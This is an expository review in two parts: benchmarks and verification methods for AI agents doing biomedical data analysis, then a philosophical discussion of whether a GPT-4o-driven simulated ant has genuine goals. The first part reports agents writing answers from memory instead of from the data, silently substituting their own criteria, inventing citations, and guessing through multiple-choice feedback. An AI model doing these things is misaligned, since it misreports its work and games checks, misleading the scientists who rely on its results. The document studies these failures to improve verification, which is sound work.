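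*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) divided the work into smaller requests, as a scientist might during a long session with an agent. Twelve models worked through 97 tasks with 662 parts, and each model's average score was between 0.43 and 0.57. When a program flagged wrong answers and let agents retry up to twice, the range rose to 0.54–0.67.

Neither test included the GPT-6 models that built the tissue simulations, so current agents may well do better. Progress has been fast. Ahn (2026) reports in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 15 to 21% of open questions correctly in the original BixBench, which had much shorter tasks.

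### Answers that don't come from the data

An agent can write a well-formatted list of genes from memory instead of getting it from the data, and this is harder to notice than a crash. Shaked and Nagisetty used a language model to describe failed attempts and grouped those that failed in similar ways. Writing the answer from memory made up half of Grok 4.3's grouped failures and at most 7% of any other model's. For a well-studied disease, such an answer can look plausible because it will contain the expected genes, but it would contain the same genes even if the patients' data showed something new.

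Agents more often analysed the data but changed the question. Between 22% and 34% of the other models' grouped failures came from using a criterion of their own. In some cases, the agent tested only candidate genes it had listed itself, when the request covered the whole dataset. These percentages are rough, since the groups cover only 42% of failed attempts and nobody checked the model's descriptions against human ones. But Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) mention a similar weakness in *Artificial Intelligence agents for biological research*, a survey of 115 studies. Agents that ranked genes by a patient's symptoms favoured well-known genes and did no better than an existing procedure.

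Language models can also invent or misuse references. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5 can make up plausible citations, mechanisms and proofs. Ahn describes an agent for cancer treatment that was tested on 20 fictional patients. About a quarter of its references (63 of 257) did not match the claims they accompanied, and six of its 245 statements were potentially harmful.

Agents can also draw unsupported conclusions from correct results. The 2026 study *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* tested whether agents could check published claims. Most systems almost never succeeded when they had only the paper. When they also had the finished outputs and only had to judge whether these supported the claim, they succeeded just 36 to 45% of the time.

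### What each kind of check can catch

Executable checks are easy to run and often work well. In a study of clinical calculations that Ahn reviews, GPT-based agents gave wrong answers 64% of the time on their own and 4.8% of the time with purpose-built calculators. With the calculators, the model only had to choose the right one and enter the right numbers. But code can run without errors and still answer the wrong question, as it does when an agent tests its own list of genes.

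Hidden criteria and held-out data make it harder for an agent to work backwards from the answer. In the multiple-choice parts of *OmicsBench*, agents tended to use feedback to guess their way through the options. With three options and three attempts, an agent that knows nothing can always succeed by trying each option. MorpheusAI avoided this by hiding its criteria, but its agents still had the papers, including the results they were supposed to reproduce, so a high score shows a good fit more than a successful prediction. A stricter test would withhold one experiment, such as the removal of half the cells, and use the finished model to predict the result. Future tests will also need new papers, because the team has published its criteria and the agents' models.

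An independent scorer needs to see how the agent reached its result. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether a language model could spot three faults in automated research: data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training; reporting only flattering measures; and reporting only the best of many attempts. The last fault can make a useless method look like a discovery. If 20 useless methods each have a 5% chance of appearing to work, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to work.

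When the model was given only the finished paper, its verdicts were right 46 to 54% of the time, about the same as chance. When it also had the logs and code, they were right 70 to 80% of the time, but false alarms were still a problem. For data leakage, the model caught 83% of real cases and wrongly flagged 22% of sound papers. If one paper in ten has data leakage, only about 30% of the flagged papers will have it, so a person still has to check each one.

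Repeating the analysis catches a different kind of error. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that models given the same data and settings can reach different results, and recommends many runs with models from at least two companies. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026), an agent wrote 30 research plans from the same instructions. The plans shared a core of physical models and steps but used different algorithms. A biologist could trust a conclusion more if it held across repeated runs, different models and different algorithms.

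A model can give the same answer on every run and still be wrong. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to pick out important genes from a statistical analysis whose correct result the researchers already knew. The models often gave nearly the same list every time, and the list often differed from the correct one. The scores in *OmicsBench* also varied little between three runs of the same task, although they were far from perfect.

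Of these checks, only laboratory tests compare a mechanism with living cells. They are slow, and a single test can mislead when agents produce many candidates. Suppose agents propose 100 mechanisms, of which five are right, and an experiment detects 80% of the right ones but also appears to confirm 5% of the wrong ones. Four right mechanisms and about five wrong ones would then appear to be confirmed. Repeating the experiment independently on those nine would leave about three right ones and probably none of the wrong ones.

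## Is the goal-directedness of a prompted model genuine?

Jimenez-Romero's prompted ants gathered about as much food as the coded ones. Someone who accepts all the behavioural measurements can still doubt that the ants, or GPT-4o, are really trying to feed a colony. They may think that the ants' rules already explain everything a goal would, that the goal belongs to the people who wrote the prompt, or that nothing inside the model represents the goal and steers the ant. People may also be asking about different things, since the model, the prompt and the harness are separate parts.

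The dispute doesn't have to be about consciousness. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) denies that any algorithm is an agent but counts bacteria as agents, without supposing that they think or intend anything.

### Does the goal predict what the model will do?

Interpretationists hold that a system has a goal if we can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming that it has the goal and acts sensibly given its beliefs. Dennett wrote in 1981 that anything we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025). Goldstein and Lederman applied the idea to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). By their definition, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them (quoted in Smolin and Wilder, *Beliefs and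 Behavior in Language Models*, 2026).

The best argument for this view is that we attribute goals to each other in the same way. We conclude that a colleague wants coffee without examining their brain. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, add that a person who could act only by producing text could still have beliefs and desires, so a model's lack of a body does not rule them out.

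Smolin and Wilder tested whether beliefs, at least, help predict what models do. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in the game Werewolf, and social-science experiments whose results the models had to forecast. They asked 16 questions about each case, some about how likely something was and others requiring a decision, often with stated penalties for mistakes. A statistical program summarised a model's answers about each case as a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used this to predict answers it had not been given.

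Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 25% chance of kidney disease, and the prompt sets the loss from a missed case at four times the loss from an unnecessary test. The expected loss is 0.25 × 4 = 1 without the test and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 with it, so the model should order the test. If the loss from a missed case is only twice as large, the expected loss without the test falls to 0.5 and the model should not order it. In general, the model should order the test when the probability of disease is above 1/(r + 1), where r is the loss from a missed case divided by the loss from an unnecessary test.

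GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model, came fairly close to these thresholds whether the prompt expressed them as probabilities, costs or bets. Weaker models' thresholds shifted with the wording. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is good evidence that an aim stated in a prompt can combine with a model's own estimates to produce predictable choices. But each choice was a single answer, so the experiment can't show whether a model would keep pursuing the aim over a long run. Smolin and Wilder also acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

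The ants are a less favourable case for interpretationists. Saying that an ant "is taking food home" predicts that it will turn towards the nest's scent when loaded, but the prompt already includes that rule. Attributing a goal to the ant would help predict behaviour that the rules don't cover. GPT-4o did behave workably in situations the final prompt doesn't mention, which is some evidence of a goal. But the prompt needed the word "only" to stop ants from going home without food, which should have been unnecessary if they were really looking for it.

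A more general objection is that the ants would move in almost the same way if GPT-4o were replaced with a saved table of its replies to all 144 possible observations. An interpretationist has to give both versions the same verdict, although one is just a list. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), interpretationists want an interpretation to be powerful and manageable as well as accurate. The table describes the ant most accurately, but "it is taking food home" is much easier to use and may also work on a new map. An interpretationist can therefore reasonably accept that the table-driven ant has a very simple goal, much as a thermostat does. People who find this absurd probably use "genuine" to mean something other than prediction.

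### A different agent in every session?

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to attributing goals to language models. Shanahan and others have noted that a slightly different prompt can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see a model as pursuing one aim in different ways. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two possible replies. Each session may create a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the varied behaviour.

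If GPT-4o's underlying goal is to please the user, it gathers food only as a means to that goal. An experimenter could test this by leaving the ant's task unchanged but adding a remark to the prompt that a starving colony would be more useful for the study. If the model's goal is to please the user, it should then forage worse. The test would be imperfect because the model might treat the remark as a new instruction.

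Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids part of the dispute by describing chatbots as quasi-agents with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system quasi-desires something if we can interpret its behaviour as desiring it, whether or not it really does. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, gives the example of Claude, which seems to quasi-desire to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists. The vocabulary is also convenient for simulated ants, but saying that an ant quasi-wants food doesn't settle whether it really wants food.

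### Whose goal is it?

Successful predictions would not persuade Jaeger, whose argument starts from how a living cell is organised. A cell makes proteins and fats from nutrients. The proteins fold into working shapes only in the right chemical surroundings, which are maintained by membranes made of proteins and fats. Proteins also run the chemistry that makes more of both. Each part depends on others that it helps to produce, and the cell dies if the process stops. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-manufacture. Jaeger regards staying alive as the cell's own goal because it follows from this organisation and nobody assigned it. An algorithm's goals, by contrast, always come from outside, for example from a programmer or whoever chose its data.

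Jaeger counts a bacterium as an agent but not GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o is vastly more complicated than the bacterium's method of finding food. The bacterium swims straight for a while and then picks a new direction at random, which it does more often when conditions get worse. Jaeger counts it as an agent because this search helps to keep it in existence, whereas GPT-4o runs exactly as before if a simulated colony gathers nothing.

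*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) accepts much of this contrast. It calls organisms "natural born autonomous" and points out that people supply the data and goals for AI systems. But it doesn't rule out autonomous machines. Pezzulo and Levin think some AI systems can already solve problems flexibly in William James's sense, and they mention new methods that make harnesses more autonomous.

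One reply to Jaeger is that organisms also got their goals from outside. Ants care about their colonies because natural selection made them that way, and no ant chose this. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls his surprise that philosophers dismissed a similar point about people, that we are survival machines for our genes, even though the biology behind it was uncontroversial. If a system's goals are only borrowed when an outside process designed it, then human goals are borrowed too.

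Defenders of autonomy can answer that natural selection has no purposes, whereas the people who wrote the prompt wanted their simulated ants to forage. Only the simulated ant's goal, therefore, could belong to someone other than the ant.

This is a real difference, but it seems that a goal that came from someone else could still become the system's own. Pezzulo and Levin describe an experiment in which researchers inject cells of a frog embryo with genetic instructions for ion channels. The channels alter the pattern of voltages in the tissue, and the tissue builds an eye in the wrong part of the body. When the researchers inject only a few cells, these recruit their uninjected neighbours to complete the eye, although the neighbours at first resist. Pezzulo and Levin call the researchers' signal a "top-level prompt" and describe an organism's genes as "a compressed set of prompts". If they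 are right that the tissue then pursues the goal of building an eye, a prompted ant's goal can't be fake merely because it came from a prompt.

The remaining objection, that nothing is at stake for the model, is stronger, but the idea of having something at stake fits real ants less well than bacteria. A worker ant carries food home largely for its nestmates, and workers usually leave reproduction to the queen, so its foraging maintains the colony more than the worker. Jaeger explains organisms that sacrifice themselves by inclusive fitness, which counts the copies of an organism's genes that its relatives pass on. That explanation relies on evolutionary history rather than on how the individual maintains itself. One could say that the colony is the agent, which Bourrat and Barron's relocation test often allows, but this would also weaken the case that a single real ant has the goal.

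Jaeger also claims that algorithms can't set their own goals or deal with ill-defined problems. The second claim is harder to defend now, since Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that divide a broad request into subgoals and try again when a plan fails. The request still comes from a user, so these agents don't refute the claim about ultimate goals. But if a harness told a model to choose its own project every morning, Jaeger could trace the choice to the instruction and the training data, and one could trace a person's career to genes and upbringing in much the same way.

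### The model, the prompt and the harness together

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls some living things scaffolded reproducers. A virus, for example, carries the information for making more viruses but relies on a cell's machinery to do it. Goals can likewise depend on outside machinery. The sentence "bring food to the nest" does nothing by itself, and GPT-4o has no ants to move until a harness calls it, but together with NetLogo they make a system that gathers food. On this view, a scaffolded agent is a goal that needs outside machinery to pursue it, and an unprompted model can supply that machinery but has no goal yet.

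Some of the evidence supports looking beyond the model itself for what has the goal. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers, like Goldstein and Lederman, rejects the idea that the model itself has beliefs and desires, because the same weights behave so differently in different conversations. Smolin and Wilder found a similar effect on a smaller scale. They had two models begin reasoning about each case five times, then asked for several probability estimates after each beginning. About half of the variation in a model's estimates for a case came from differences between the beginnings. To predict a model's answer, it helps to know the text in its input as well as its weights.

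Accounts differ on how much to count as the agent. Chalmers thinks we talk to a thread, a series of model runs that each take over the same conversation. Beckmann and Butlin favour the model as it runs in a single conversation, partly because each new token draws on stored internal results from earlier tokens as well as on the text. In Llama 3 70B, they count 64,000 links between the 101st token and these stored results. They think the characters that models adopt are also promising candidates.

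The ants are poor candidates for genuine goal-directedness on either account, because they have no memory. A typical 23-step trip home would be made by 23 agents, each lasting for one reply. Only the simulation's records, such as the ant's position and whether it is carrying food, last for the whole trip.

This is a good reason to include the harness, which also enforces part of the goal by preventing ants from dropping food outside the nest. Ants prompted to "scatter the food around the map" could not do it. An experimenter could find where the goal is set by replacing one part at a time. If the ants take the food somewhere else under a new prompt, the prompt helps to set the goal. If a new model only makes the ants faster or slower, the model is carrying out the goal rather than setting it.

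The boundary could be wider still, since the ants also depend on OpenAI's servers and the engineers who maintain them. A system that included those engineers and the researchers who chose the task would come much closer to maintaining itself and setting its own goals, but only because it contained people.

Scaffolded agency therefore mostly shifts the question from the model to the whole assembly of model, prompt and harness. This shift is useful because the prompt and harness shape so much of the behavior that "Does GPT-4o want food?" is a poor question. But we still need a standard, such as prediction or self-maintenance, to judge whether the assembly has a genuine goal.

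### What would a goal inside the model look like?

Representationalists, such as the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, look for an internal state that stands for something and has the right effects on behaviour. An ant with a goal would need a state that represents food reaching the nest and causes the moves that get it there. This view is attractive mainly because it can distinguish GPT-4o from the table of saved replies, which has 144 separate entries and nothing that connects them. If one state steered the ant in all 144 situations, we would have some reason to expect sensible behaviour in a new one.

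Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world. Their main example is a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a description of the board. A probe of its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. They also cite evidence that models' outputs depend on internal states like these. But representing the board is not the same as wanting to win, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have desires. They expect that question to become clearer for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model.

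*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists requirements for counting an internal state as a belief, such as that it occurs in various domains and helps generate the system's output. Similar requirements for a goal could be tested in an experiment with prompted ants, but this would need an open model, because researchers outside OpenAI can't inspect GPT-4o's internal states.

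Suppose the simulation also contained a pond with its own scent, and the prompt told half the ants to take food there instead of to the nest. Researchers could look for a pattern of activations that differed between the two groups. The pattern might only reflect the word "pond" in the prompt, so the nest ants' prompt should mention the pond too, perhaps by saying that other ants take food there. The researchers would then copy the pond ants' pattern into a nest ant without changing its prompt.

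If the pattern encodes the goal, the nest ant should now head for the pond from any direction when carrying food and otherwise search as usual. If the pattern encodes only a move, the ant will turn the same way wherever the pond is. Random changes of the same size should have neither effect. A positive result would be strong evidence that the model represents a goal, especially if the pattern also worked with differently worded prompts and on maps not used to find it.

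Nobody appears to have done this experiment. Arghal and colleagues could not change GPT-OSS-20B's moves by copying one layer's activations, but the model could still have an internal goal that is spread over many layers.

The representational requirement may also be too strict, because the self-repairing grids in Hartl, Levin and Pio-Lopez's review tend to restore their lizard pattern even if we can't find a representation of it inside them.

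If the prompt counts as part of the system, however, half of the requirement is easy to meet, because the prompt states the goal in plain English. The goal must also cause the ant's actions, and whether it does will remain unknown until someone runs the simulation with the task removed from the prompt and the rules kept.

### Different verdicts on the same ant

| Standard | Ant controlled by GPT-4o | Same ant controlled by a saved table | Real worker ant |
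|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | Has a simple goal if the goal helps to predict its moves | Same verdict | Has goals |
| Autonomy | No goal of its own | No goal of its own | Has goals, though its foraging mainly maintains the colony |
| Representation, counting only the model or table | Unknown | No goal, only separate replies | Depends on what its nervous system encodes |
| Representation, counting the prompt as well | The prompt states the goal, but this may not affect the ant's moves | No goal, because the table no longer uses the prompt | Does not apply |

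Scaffolded agency changes what we judge, as the last two rows show, but it doesn't change the standard we use, so it has no row of its own.

The ants in the first two columns move in almost exactly the same way, so an interpretationist can't distinguish them. A representationalist might, but only after finding out what happens inside the model. Jaeger can deny that either ant is genuinely goal-directed without examining either, because neither does anything to keep itself in existence.

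Giving the prompted ant a memory would strengthen the interpretationist case that it has a goal. An ant that remembered failing to get past a wall could try another route, and if the prompt had no rule about walls, the ant's goal would explain this better than its rules. On Chalmers's account, the whole trip home could then belong to one thread. Jaeger's verdict would stay the same, even if the simulated ant had to eat to stay alive. Jaeger accepts that software can imitate self-manufacture, but in a computer the program and the hardware are separate, so a simulated metabolism does nothing to build or repair the machine it runs on.
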